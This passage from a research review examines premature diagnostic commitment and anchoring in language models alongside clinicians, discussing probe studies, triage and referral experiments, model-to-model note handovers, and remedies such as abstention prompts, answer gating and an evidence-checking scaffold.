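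It is more plausible that models know what a decisive finding means but do not notice that it is missing. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) gave a model two of the three paragraphs it needed to answer a question. The model seldom answered correctly without the last paragraph in the chain, but its confidence was about the same whichever two it saw, so its confidence followed the amount of evidence rather than the content. After training to correct this, the model's confidence stayed low until it saw the last paragraph.

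The paper's medical example is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray showing an obstruction is a reason to order a biopsy, but other conditions can produce the same X-ray. Only a biopsy that finds no nerve cells confirms the diagnosis. A model whose confidence grows with every finding could easily answer after the X-ray. Such growing confidence would also explain why models in *TCM-DiagCommit* committed more often as evidence accumulated, even though it was still insufficient.

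### Answers inside the model before the working ends

A model may settle on its final answer long before it finishes writing out its reasoning. Researchers check for this by training a small program, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's internal states, which are lists of numbers the model computes at each word.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with two other ways of predicting a model's final answer, using DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. One cut the reasoning off partway and made the model answer immediately. The other had a separate language model read the unfinished reasoning and judge whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the beginning, but the separate model could not identify it until later. On GPQA-Diamond,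 a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

The mismatch is the difference between how fast the probe and the reader improved. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the harder science questions. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some mismatch remained on the science questions. Answers also became readable earlier in larger models. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) looks for the answer even earlier, at the last word of the prompt, before any reasoning, and tries to change it by altering the model's internal state.

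However, a probe that predicts a model's final answer may be detecting a word the model is about to write rather than a conclusion it has reached. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained one probe to predict the final answer and another to predict the next candidate the model would mention. They applied both just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate in puzzles it went on to solve. The probes identified the next candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. The final answer was still unreadable 16 tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but the probe was right 85.7% of the time one token before.

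Han and colleagues also found the reverse. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B's final answer to MMLU questions was easier to decode with a probe than the next candidate. The two experiments used different models, tasks and types of probe, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

Cutting off a model's reasoning and then letting it continue can be a misleading test of early commitment. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that a model which always picks the most probable next word will reproduce the same text from any point along it, so reaching the same answer again proves nothing about early commitment. Boppana and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the model to answer immediately.

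The answer thus seems to form almost at once on easy recall questions and gradually on hard ones. In both cases the prompt already contained all the evidence, so the model did not commit prematurely in the sense that matters for diagnosis. Still, these studies suggest why reasoning mode might fail to prevent early submission in MedEVM, since reasoning that follows a settled answer is a poor check on it. Testing this explanation would require probing a model as new findings arrive.

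### Repeated runs of the same question

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) studied agents that gather evidence in steps. They gave Llama-3.1-70B 100 questions from HotpotQA, which often requires combining facts from several articles, and ran each question ten times with some randomness. At each step the agent wrote a thought, took an action such as a search, and read the result.

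They recorded the internal state at the end of step 4, a list of 8,192 numbers written h, and compared every pair of runs of the same question:

cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (|hᵢ| × |hⱼ|)

similarity = the average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs

Mehta and Datta use "representational commitment" to mean high cosine similarity between runs. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and ten runs give 45 pairs to compare. They measured how steady the agent's behaviour was by dividing the standard deviation of its step count by the mean step count.

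Questions with more similar states had steadier runs. The correlation between similarity and variation in length was −0.35 at step 4, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the differences in steadiness. The relationship was absent in the first two steps. Mehta and Datta also found it in Qwen-2.5-72B (−0.65) and Phi-3-Medium (−0.36), and in Llama on another set of questions, StrategyQA (−0.83 at step 3). They picked the strongest layer separately in each replication, which somewhat inflates these correlations. On the harder half of the HotpotQA questions, the correlation in Llama was practically zero (−0.02).

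Shared evidence explains much of the result. Runs that retrieve the same articles process nearly the same text, so their internal states are similar, and they are also likely to need a similar number of steps. The overlap in retrieved text predicted steadiness better than the internal states did (−0.63). After Mehta and Datta controlled for this overlap, the states predicted nothing further.

The measure also cannot identify wrong answers, because it compares runs only with each other. If the agent misreads a question the same way in all ten runs, they look as settled as ten runs in which it read the question correctly. Average similarity was 0.903 for 62 questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 for 21 it consistently got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The answers to some of those 21 may have been right, because the scoring behind the main results, which gave an accuracy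 of 70%, appears to have been strict about wording. With more lenient scoring in a later experiment, the ordinary agent was right 92.3% of the time and consistently wrong on only four of the 100 questions.

Mehta and Datta also built a monitor that predicts from partial runs whether a question will produce steady behaviour. Given one steady and one variable question, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time using three runs and 97% using ten. These figures leave out the middle 60% of questions, which are the hardest to classify. Such a monitor could help people decide which questions are worth running more times, but not which answers to trust.

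In some runs of the last experiment, the agent received an instruction after step 3 to commit to a strategy and not change it or start over. In the comparison runs, it received neutral text of the same length or no added text.

| | Nothing added | Neutral text | Told to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity at step 4 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Variation in run length | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

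The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the neutral text. Its 15% reduction compared with the ordinary agent was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy did not improve, and agents still gave wrong answers to all four questions they had consistently gotten wrong. The neutral text made states more similar but behaviour, if anything, more variable, so similar states can simply reflect shared wording. The experiment also did not show any agent rejecting evidence that would have corrected it, so it measures settling in general rather than settling too soon.

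### Which causes have experimental support

The best-supported explanation for why early answers persist is the influence of the model's own earlier text. Several groups changed only that text, and the answers improved. Experiments also show that withholding the question prevents early answers, though apparently mostly because the model has no chance to give one. Rewards can make a small model more or less willing to answer, but their role in commercial models' early answers is conjecture. Missing medical knowledge could explain some of the errors in MedEVM, but many others contradict that explanation. Models' failure to notice that decisive evidence is missing fits more of the data, but no experiment has yet shown that correcting this failure makes a model wait for the right finding.

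## Comparison with premature closure and diagnostic momentum in clinicians

Doctors also settle on diagnoses too early, even though, unlike language models, they are not trained with rewards for single replies and do not reread everything they have said before speaking again. Comparing the two can therefore help show how much of the problem comes from how language models work and how much comes from evidence that would mislead anyone.

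### Where the clinical terms come from

Diagnostic momentum entered the medical literature largely through the emergency physician Pat Croskerry. *The importance of cognitive errors in diagnosis and strategies to minimize them* (2003) uses his term "cognitive dispositions to respond" for failures of perception, failed mental shortcuts and biases, a group that includes diagnostic momentum.

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) reviewed 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors involved injury, including 33 deaths. In seven cases they found only factors that were nobody's fault, and in the other 93 they counted 548 contributing factors, nearly six per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the cases, and system problems, such as poor communication, to 65%. Premature closure was the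 most common single cause, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

Every case in that review was an error, so it cannot show how often doctors stop considering alternatives and turn out to be right. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* gives some idea of how often this happens. Two assessors reviewed 70 simulated emergencies handled by 25 first-year doctors, such as dangerously low blood sugar in a diabetic patient waiting for surgery. They saw premature closure in 78.6% of the sessions and anchoring in 75.7%, yet the doctors reached the right diagnosis in 85%. Anchoring was associated with slower diagnoses. If premature closure is that common among doctors who reach the right diagnosis, a review of errors alone will make it look more dangerous than it is.

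### A note from the triage nurse

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for anchoring in ordinary practice, using the records of 108,019 visits to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All the patients had heart failure and came in short of breath, which can also be a sign of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Before the doctor sees a patient, a triage nurse records the reason for the visit. The nurse's entry mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits. The table gives the results, adjusted for differences between the patients and between the doctors.

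| | Entry mentions heart failure | Entry does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Patients given a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The most important result is that the two groups had nearly the same rate of embolism at 30 days. Doctors would be right to test less if nurses mentioned heart failure mainly when an embolism was unlikely. Allowing for chance, however, the embolism rate could be at most about a fifth lower when nurses mentioned heart failure, whereas the testing rate was a third lower. Doctors probably missed some embolisms altogether, and more of them in the group they tested less, which would make the reduced testing even harder to justify.

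Ly and colleagues conclude that an entry mentioning heart failure delayed diagnoses. The evidence for this is weaker, because only about 4,400 visits had such an entry, and before adjustment about two patients among them had emergency diagnoses. The researchers also cannot tell whether doctors reacted to the entry or to patients saying that their heart failure was back, and they have no data on whether anyone was harmed.

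Opening findings steered GPT-5.6 in much the same way when it interviewed simulated patients with two diseases.

### A diagnosis in the referral letter

*Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on medical interns that controlled what the previous doctor had written. The researchers wrote six fictional referral letters from general practitioners to an emergency department. Each letter had three versions: one gave only the main complaint (such as abdominal pain), one suggested the right diagnosis (such as ovarian torsion), and one suggested a plausible wrong diagnosis (such as appendicitis). Forty-four interns in the Netherlands diagnosed the patients in two letters of each version. They then went through the letters again and listed the other diagnoses they would consider.

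Without a suggestion, the interns listed 1.85 alternatives on average, compared with 1.52 after a correct suggestion and 1.42 after an incorrect one. Their accuracy was 46%, 57% and 51% respectively, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Their confidence and speed did not change reliably either.

A wrong suggestion narrowed the differential without any detectable loss of accuracy. But the accuracy analysis covered only 39 interns, each with two letters per version, and by a rough calculation a wrong suggestion could have lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points without the study detecting it. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter lists may simply have been more efficient. A missing alternative, like the tumour that dropped off the list in the vasculitis case, could still matter later, because a doctor can return more easily to a diagnosis already on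 the list if the patient's condition changes.

### Distracting findings

Al Essa and colleagues gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some of which had what they call a salient distracting finding at the beginning or the end. One case describes a 45-year-old man who drinks heavily and has pain in the upper abdomen, spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin and an enlarged, irregular liver. These are signs of cirrhosis. The distracting finding is his surgery for prostate cancer five years ago, which suggests that the cancer has come back. The students read the history, examination and laboratory results on separate screens, and a program timed them.

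*Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) had earlier compared GPT-4 with 72 residents (doctors training in a specialty) on cases of the same kind, giving the model each case 50 times. GPT-4 is now an old model, but few other studies have run the same experiment on both a model and doctors.

| | No distracting finding | At the beginning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
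| Students: accuracy | 27% | 11% | 17% |
| Students: chose the diagnosis the finding suggests | 13% | 33% | 30% |
| Students: reading time per word | 0.49 s | 0.44 s | 0.46 s |
| Residents: accuracy | 54% | 39% | 44% |
| GPT-4: accuracy | 58% | 25% | 34% |

Al Essa and colleagues interpret students' reading times as the first direct measurement of premature closure. Students who saw the distracting finding early read the case about 11% faster, as if they had already made up their minds. When the finding came at the end, reading time did not differ reliably from normal.

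That comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a finding at the end cannot speed up the reading of earlier pages. On the laboratory page, the last of the three, students read fastest in the late condition, at 0.45 seconds per word compared with 0.54 without a distracting finding, although the differences on that page could be due to chance. Al Essa and colleagues also asked students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and told them that "the first impression is often correct", which may have encouraged the effect. They acknowledge this, and also that students may have skimmed the later pages for confirmation, which would be confirmation bias.

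### Norman's objection

Norman (2026) questions whether the experiment shows a bias at all in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary published with it. The students do not know that the finding is a distraction, so to them it is one more piece of clinical information, and a history of prostate cancer does make a recurrence more likely. Any program that applied Bayes' rule to the case would also move towards the wrong diagnosis. Norman used AI to run such an analysis on the cirrhosis case and reports that it did so.

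Comparing early and late findings tests this objection, because their order makes no difference to a Bayesian who has read the whole case. If the objection explained the whole effect, early and late findings would lower accuracy equally. The students' accuracy was 11% with the early finding and 17% with the late one, a difference that Al Essa and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. Accuracy was also lower with the early finding among the residents (by 5 points) and in GPT-4 (by 9 points), which makes a small order effect more believable. But the students' cases came from earlier experiments by the same research group, so all three results may reflect peculiarities of the same few cases.

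Even if the order effect is real, it accounts for only about a third of the accuracy that the students and residents lost when the finding came early, and a little over a quarter of what GPT-4 lost. The rest of the loss occurs wherever the finding appears, and Norman's objection explains its direction.

How much a history of prostate cancer should change the diagnosis depends on the other evidence. Suppose that the other evidence favours cirrhosis over recurrent cancer by 20 to 1, and that the history is five times as probable if the cancer has recurred. The history lowers the odds to 4 to 1, so cirrhosis is still the better answer, and a student who switches has given the history too much weight or the liver signs too little. If the other evidence favours cirrhosis by only 3 to 1, the history shifts the odds to 5 to 3 in favour of recurrent cancer, and switching is correct. The accuracy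 scores look the same in both situations, and an analysis of one case cannot show which is typical.

Al Essa and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the effect disappeared among doctors who knew the findings that separate the look-alike diseases. If so, the cases contained enough evidence for the right answer, and the doctors who went wrong did not know how much weight to give each finding. That seems to conflict with the review by Graber and colleagues, in which inadequate knowledge was uncommon. The two papers may be measuring different things, since an experienced internist can know both diseases well and still not know which finding best tells them apart. The students were right in only 27% of the undisturbed cases, so they evidently lacked other knowledge as well.

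The objection is harder to apply to the triage notes, because the mention of heart failure carried no detectable information about embolisms. It also fails for some of the model results. In MedEVM, Feng and colleagues tried inserting the misleading observation after the decisive finding, when the evidence had already ruled out the diagnosis that the observation suggested. The models still shifted towards that diagnosis and ranked the correct one first less often. Order itself may matter less. For example, moving the laboratory results in MINT hardly changed the accuracy of GPT-5-mini's first answers.

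### What has helped doctors

In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Croskerry proposed that doctors learn to monitor their own thinking and use set routines to stop errors before they reach the patient. In *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, Ely, Graber and Croskerry later borrowed the checklist from aviation and described three kinds: a general reminder of how to think through a case, a list of diagnoses to consider for a given symptom, and a list of common pitfalls for particular diseases. Both papers propose methods rather than test them. Ely and colleagues wrote that much was known about how faulty thinking leads to errors but little about how to prevent them.

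Norman similarly concluded in 2026 that there is little evidence that teaching doctors to recognise specific biases reduces their errors. The review cited for this dates from 2012, so it does not cover more recent trials. Biases are probably hard to teach partly because expert reviewers often disagree about which bias a case shows. Practice alone does not seem to help either. Over a year of simulations, the first-year doctors improved in leadership and teamwork, but anchoring and premature closure stayed as common as before.

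Deliberate reflection has better support. It requires the doctor to list alternative diagnoses and then go through the findings for and against each one. Staal and colleagues cite research in which it reduced errors due to bias. In their own study, they asked participants to list alternatives only after all six diagnoses, in case listing them earlier triggered reflection. Experiments cited by Al Essa and colleagues suggest that teaching doctors which findings separate two similar diseases also works. A general warning about bias leaves the doctor to work out what to compare, but both of these methods make the doctor compare the leading diagnosis with a specific alternative, finding by finding, as Bayes' rule requires.

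Warnings have had a modest effect on models too. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, added a misleading sentence to each of 1,273 medical exam questions, then warned six models, all now old, about that kind of bias. The warning raised average accuracy on the misleading questions by 3.5 to 6.5 points in five models and had no effect on the sixth.

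### Models and clinicians on the same conversations

On SDBench, the physicians scored far below the models, though they worked under conditions that limited their performance. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, found the reverse in emergency triage. The task is to rate a patient's urgency on a five-level scale from the patient's conversation with a nurse. In one experiment, six models and three emergency clinicians read the same 50 simulated conversations in stages and decided at each stage whether to give a rating or read on.

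Most of the models gave their rating a quarter or half of the way through the conversation that followed the opening complaint. The clinicians usually waited longer. On a measure of agreement with the correct rating, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, and the best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.30. With reasoning mode off, GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.22. The clinicians' high scores suggest that the correct rating was fairly obvious to a trained reader in these simulated conversations, so the gap might be narrower in real triage.

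Early commitment explains little of that gap. In the main experiment, the models had to rate urgency at every stage, and their agreement across 425 simulated conversations hardly improved after the first four turns, in which the patient states the main complaint. The same models scored 0.59 to 0.70 when given the full written record of each case instead. They could rate urgency reasonably well from a structured record, but more conversation did not help them, and making them wait would not have changed that. Turning on reasoning mode did not help most of them either.

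Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring on the chief complaint. Deleting the complaint changed the scores, whereas deleting later parts of the conversation made almost no difference. But when they moved the complaint to the end, the final scores were the same as when it came first. The models therefore seem to give too much weight to the complaint itself, wherever it appears, rather than to whatever comes first. Shuffling the whole conversation did change the scores. Srirag and colleagues take this as evidence that the opening fixes the decision, but the scores may also have changed because a shuffled conversation is harder to follow.

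For the four open models, the researchers measured the probability given to the correct rating. Over the conversation, its typical value fell to between about a half and a sixth of its value after the complaint. The evidence appears to have pushed the models away from the truth, but part of the fall could come from growing confidence, because a model that makes the same mistakes with more certainty gives the correct ratings a lower probability.

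Schmidt and colleagues repeated with GPT-4 two experiments in which residents had first dealt with one disease and then diagnosed similar-looking cases of other diseases. The residents still had the earlier disease in mind, and their accuracy fell by about 15 points. GPT-4's accuracy did not fall, even when the prompt told it to keep the earlier cases in mind. But it lost accuracy when the patient's own history contained misleading information.

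### Do models err like novices?

Braitsch and colleagues argue that the models in their blood cancer cases failed in the same ways as inexperienced doctors. No doctors worked through the cases, so the comparison relies on published descriptions of novices. Errors of reasoning appeared in 8.8% of the models' written samples and in more than three quarters of the first-year doctors' sessions. This gap probably reflects differences in how the errors were assessed more than differences in reasoning. Assessors watched the doctors work and questioned them through actors, while the models' grader, itself a language model, had only written text. If human experts disagree about which bias a case shows, the labels from a single model deserve some caution too.

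In one case, 29 models started with the correct diagnosis, myelodysplastic syndrome, but 26 of them had lost full marks by the last round. The models had correctly updated to acute myeloid leukaemia, which the syndrome had developed into, but they lost marks for leaving out details of its classification. Braitsch and colleagues describe this as anchoring on an initial level of precision, which is a broad use of the term. This error is different from premature closure among doctors, which usually means sticking to the wrong disease and is more dangerous.

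The models' written reasoning also scored well on a rubric for judging clinical reasoning. Ninety-one per cent of the samples reached the threshold for high quality, even though average accuracy on the benchmark was 56 per cent. A doctor who reads such an explanation can therefore tell little from its quality about whether the model asked for enough information.

### How a diagnosis gains weight as it travels

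Most research on models tests a single model in a single conversation, where diagnostic momentum cannot arise. Double counting can cause this momentum. Suppose a doctor thinks two diagnoses are equally likely, then sees a finding that is three times as probable under the first. That diagnosis now has a probability of 75%, which the doctor writes in the notes. A second doctor starts from 75%, sees the same finding in the record and counts it again, reaching 90%. A third doctor who does the same reaches 96%. Each doctor's arithmetic is correct, but the probability has risen from 75% to 96% without any new evidence.

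A colleague's diagnosis is therefore useful only insofar as it rests on evidence the reader has not already counted. The reader can judge this only if the notes record what the diagnosis rests on and how sure the writer was. *Functional Neurological Symptom Disorder Obscured by Incomplete Diagnostic Communication* (Jackson, Ruby and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the notes left this out. A 24-year-old woman suddenly lost strength and feeling in her left leg. Her doctors suspected an autoimmune disease of the nerves in the lower back and pelvis, and treated her with steroids, antibodies and plasma exchange, without lasting benefit.

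The specialist centre that saw her next came to suspect a functional neurological disorder, in which the nervous system works abnormally without structural damage. But it discharged her with the label "suspected plexopathy", the nerve disease, and mentioned its own leading explanation in only one vague line. The rehabilitation team had to identify the functional disorder itself, from a physical sign and a psychological assessment, and learned of the earlier suspicion only by calling the centre.

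The authors present the case as a warning about diagnostic momentum, but the label did not hold, because the next team examined the patient afresh. As in the vasculitis case, the handover omitted the doubt about the diagnosis. A model that works only from the record could not have tested her leg to make up for that omission.

### Models that receive a clinician's diagnosis

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the referral-letter one, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model listed possible diagnoses by itself, then with an expert's list that included the correct diagnosis, and then with a misleading list that omitted it. The prompt included an instruction to carry out its own analysis.

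On average, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's list and 5.4 points less often with the misleading list. The misleading list lowered GPT-4o's rate by 29.8 points but barely lowered Gemini 3 Pro's. It lowered GPT-5's rate by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points with it, so reasoning seems to have protected the model here, unlike in MedEVM.

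On these averages, showing a model the clinician's list would help on balance if the list contained the right diagnosis more than about a fifth of the time. But much of the gain may come from copying, as Lopez and colleagues point out, and a clinician learns nothing from seeing their own list again. Copying is also dangerous when the advice is bad. The misleading notes also recommended unsuitable next steps, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that expert raters considered potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro, at its higher reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

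When Lopez and colleagues told three models that the clinician was uncertain, the models recovered accuracy lost to the misleading list and kept the benefit of the expert list. The specialist centre's discharge letter left out this kind of information about uncertainty.

The apparent source of a wrong diagnosis also matters. On the exam questions of Schmidgall and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 14% when it was told that most colleagues favoured a wrong answer, but by only 0.2% when it was told that it had previously been confident of that answer itself. Gemma 3 12B did keep to its own earlier answer in the latitude experiments, but it was shown that answer, whereas GPT-4 was only told about its past confidence. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 7 to 9 points of accuracy when simulated patients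 had misdiagnosed themselves, and the much older GPT-3.5 lost 39.

An experimenter can isolate the inherited belief more cleanly by supplying it as a number. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) uses hospital data and attaches an invented earlier risk estimate of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% to the same patient record. Because the record doesn't change, any consistent shift in the model's new estimate comes from the earlier estimate.

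### Notes that one model writes and another reads

The closest counterpart to diagnostic momentum between agents is in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026). One model rewrote a passage in each of 300 hospital patients' records, adding a diagnosis that was not in the original and wording it as an unresolved possibility. A second model then read the whole record and summarised the hospital stay. The comparison record contained the same rewritten passage without the added diagnosis.

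With Gemma 4 26B as the reader, the added diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. Rates for five other readers ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the difference. But the reader turned the possibility into a confirmed diagnosis in at most 0.6% of cases, so it almost always preserved the uncertainty in the handover, and did so more often than the specialist centre.

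It is also debatable whether repeating the possibility was a mistake, since the record mentioned it and a careful human summary might have too. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and considered only 14 of the added diagnoses unsupported by the record. Seven of these reappeared, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. So a tentative diagnosis can do harm even if no one treats it as certain.

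Liu and colleagues also tested whether repetition alone affects the summaries. Inserting passages copied from earlier human notes made little difference, even when the inserted text made up half of the record. Inserting summaries written by a model lowered the quality of the new summaries slightly but consistently. The cause was the content of the inserted summaries, since rewording the copied notes in a model's own style had no effect. In MedEVM, Feng and colleagues similarly compared inserting a repeat of earlier evidence with inserting irrelevant text. The models' next response differed between the two in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, but relabelling the candidate diagnoses alone had changed outcomes about as often.

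*EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of emergency admissions, gives more reason to worry about repetition. A clinician who reviewed a model's explanations for 1,000 visits noticed that the model often named a chronic condition from the patient's history instead of the new problem. For example, when a patient with cirrhosis arrived confused because of the failing liver, the model answered "cirrhosis". The paper attributes this to how often such conditions appear in the record. But these conditions are also real diagnoses that bear on the new problem, so their relevance could cause the same error.

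All of these experiments cover a single handover, as do the studies of triage notes and referral letters. If each summary had a 25% chance of keeping a tentative diagnosis, and each model saw only the previous summary, the diagnosis would remain after two handovers about 6% of the time and after three less than 2%, so it would not gain momentum. But in a real hospital the original note stays in the record alongside every summary that repeats it, so later readers would see the diagnosis more and more often. Liu and colleagues leave an experiment with several rounds of notes to future work.

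## Remedies that delay or check the answer

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model in the prompt to hold back when it is unsure. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested such an instruction on five models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. They removed the correct option from 495 medical exam questions and mixed these with about as many intact ones. The model could always abstain, so choosing any option on an altered question counted as premature closure. The safety prompt added a requirement to abstain unless the model was highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

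They also used 861 open-ended questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written scoring criteria, and 191 adversarial queries in which physicians tried to provoke an unsafe answer. For these questions, the safety prompt told the model to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty rather than speculate. The table gives rates of premature closure without and with the safety prompt. The exam column covers the American questions, and the African ones gave similar figures.

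| Model | Exam questions with no right option | HealthBench | Adversarial queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

On the exam questions, Grok 3 improved most but became less accurate on the intact questions. The other four models lost only about one percentage point on those, so the prompt did more than make them cautious overall. But they still picked a wrong option on 42% to 65% of the American questions with no right answer.

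The safety prompt reduced premature closure on HealthBench by 4.2 to 7.9 points. In 250 of the 861 questions, the user had given enough information, so a direct answer could not count as premature. Without those questions, the average baseline rate of 30% would be about 42%. The models did worst on questions that lacked context but sounded harmless, such as one about recurrent hand tremors. They closed prematurely on 73% to 96% of these, compared with 5% to 36% of urgent questions that lacked context. For the harmless-sounding questions, the grader checked whether the model asked for clarification, but the safety prompt contained no instruction to ask. A prompt with that instruction might work better. The grader was GPT-5.4, one of the five models, though a second grader mostly agreed with it.

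These tests measure whether a model answers when information is missing, but not whether it would wait for later evidence, because the model replies only once and the exam questions are missing an answer option rather than a finding. On the psychiatric notes, where evidence did arrive in stages, a cautious prompt reduced premature diagnoses but left many patients without a diagnosis.

### Blocking early answers

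Feng and colleagues used an intervention called Natural Gate to test directly whether early answers cause errors in MedEVM. They reran every case that a model had answered before the sufficiency boundary. Whenever the model tried to answer before the boundary in the rerun, the program did not record the answer and delivered the next finding. For example, if the boundary was turn 12, the program blocked attempts at turns 7 and 10. At turn 12, it removed the block without telling the model, which could then answer or keep waiting.

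Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points across the nine models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Cases answered early | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the gate | Gain over all 1,050 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,041 | 10.4% | 55.6% | 44.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 825 | 19.4% | 67.8% | 38.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 371 | 32.6% | 62.3% | 10.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 384 | 47.1% | 82.8% | 13.0 points |
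| Kimi-K2.6 | 178 | 45.5% | 77.0% | 5.3 points |

This is much better evidence of causation than a comparison of early and late answers, which usually come from different patients. Here the same model saw the same case in the same order, and the gate only stopped an early answer from ending the case. Some models lost a few correct diagnoses (1.9% to 6.2% of the cases), but they corrected far more errors. Feng and colleagues don't report reruns without the gate, so chance differences between runs could explain a little of the gain, though not much of it in Qwen3-8B, which answers early in practically every case.

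Besides delaying the answer, the gate deleted the blocked diagnoses from the conversation, so the model's wrong guesses were gone by the time it reached the boundary. Since models tend to stick with their earlier replies, a gate that left the guesses in the conversation might help less.

Nobody could use Natural Gate on a real patient, because it requires knowing in advance where the boundary is. A doctor halfway through a case doesn't know whether the decisive finding will come next, in ten turns or never. The gain is best read as a rough estimate of how much good timing helps each model.

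### One turn of EVD-Harness

EVD-Harness, Feng and colleagues' scaffold, replaces the annotated boundary with a check on the evidence so far. First, a language model reads published case reports and builds a reference wiki about pairs of diseases that doctors confuse. For each pair, the wiki records what the diseases have in common and which finding tells them apart. Feng and colleagues excluded the reports behind MedEVM from the wiki's sources.

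In the fungus-ball case, the ninth turn would go roughly like this:

1. The tissue result arrives, showing branching fungal threads, and the program adds it to a ledger of all the evidence.
2. The program searches the wiki for pages on how the ten candidates differ, such as what separates a fungus ball from fluid caused by poor ventilation.
3. The model reads the ledger, the pages and a record of the last two actions, and either waits or proposes a diagnosis. Suppose it proposes the fungus ball.
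4. The same model reviews the proposal in a separate conversation, in the role of a witness. It explains which findings favour the fungus ball over its rivals, looks for missing information that could change the choice, and accepts the proposal or asks to wait. It also quotes the findings it relied on.
5. The program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the ledger. The model gets one chance to correct a bad quotation.
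6. The program submits the diagnosis if the witness accepted it, found no important gap and quoted the record correctly. Otherwise it waits for the next finding.

The quotation check catches invented findings, but it can't catch a real finding that the model has misread.

| Model | Accuracy | Premature | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% → 75.6% | 50.2% → 14.9% | 2.7% → 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9% → 68.4% | 22.3% → 17.8% | 39.3% → 1.3% |
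| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% → 62.9% | 36.0% → 14.4% | 16.4% → 6.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.2% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 20.4% | 5.3% → 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% → 85.3% | 11.3% → 10.9% | 59.8% → 8.4% |

The gains range from 12.0 to 51.1 points. Shuffling the findings changed 28.5% to 44.5% of outcomes without the scaffold and 0.9% to 4.5% with it.

### Timing, knowledge and unanswered cases

EVD-Harness changes several things at once, so the overall gain does not show how much better timing contributes. Feng and colleagues used 200 cases to test versions with parts removed. In the table, "procedure only" is the version with the scaffold's reply format and short record of past actions, but without the wiki or the witness.

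| Accuracy | No scaffold | Procedure only | With witness | With wiki | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59.5% | 57.5% | 63.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.0% | 46.5% | 50.5% | 58.5% | 63.0% |
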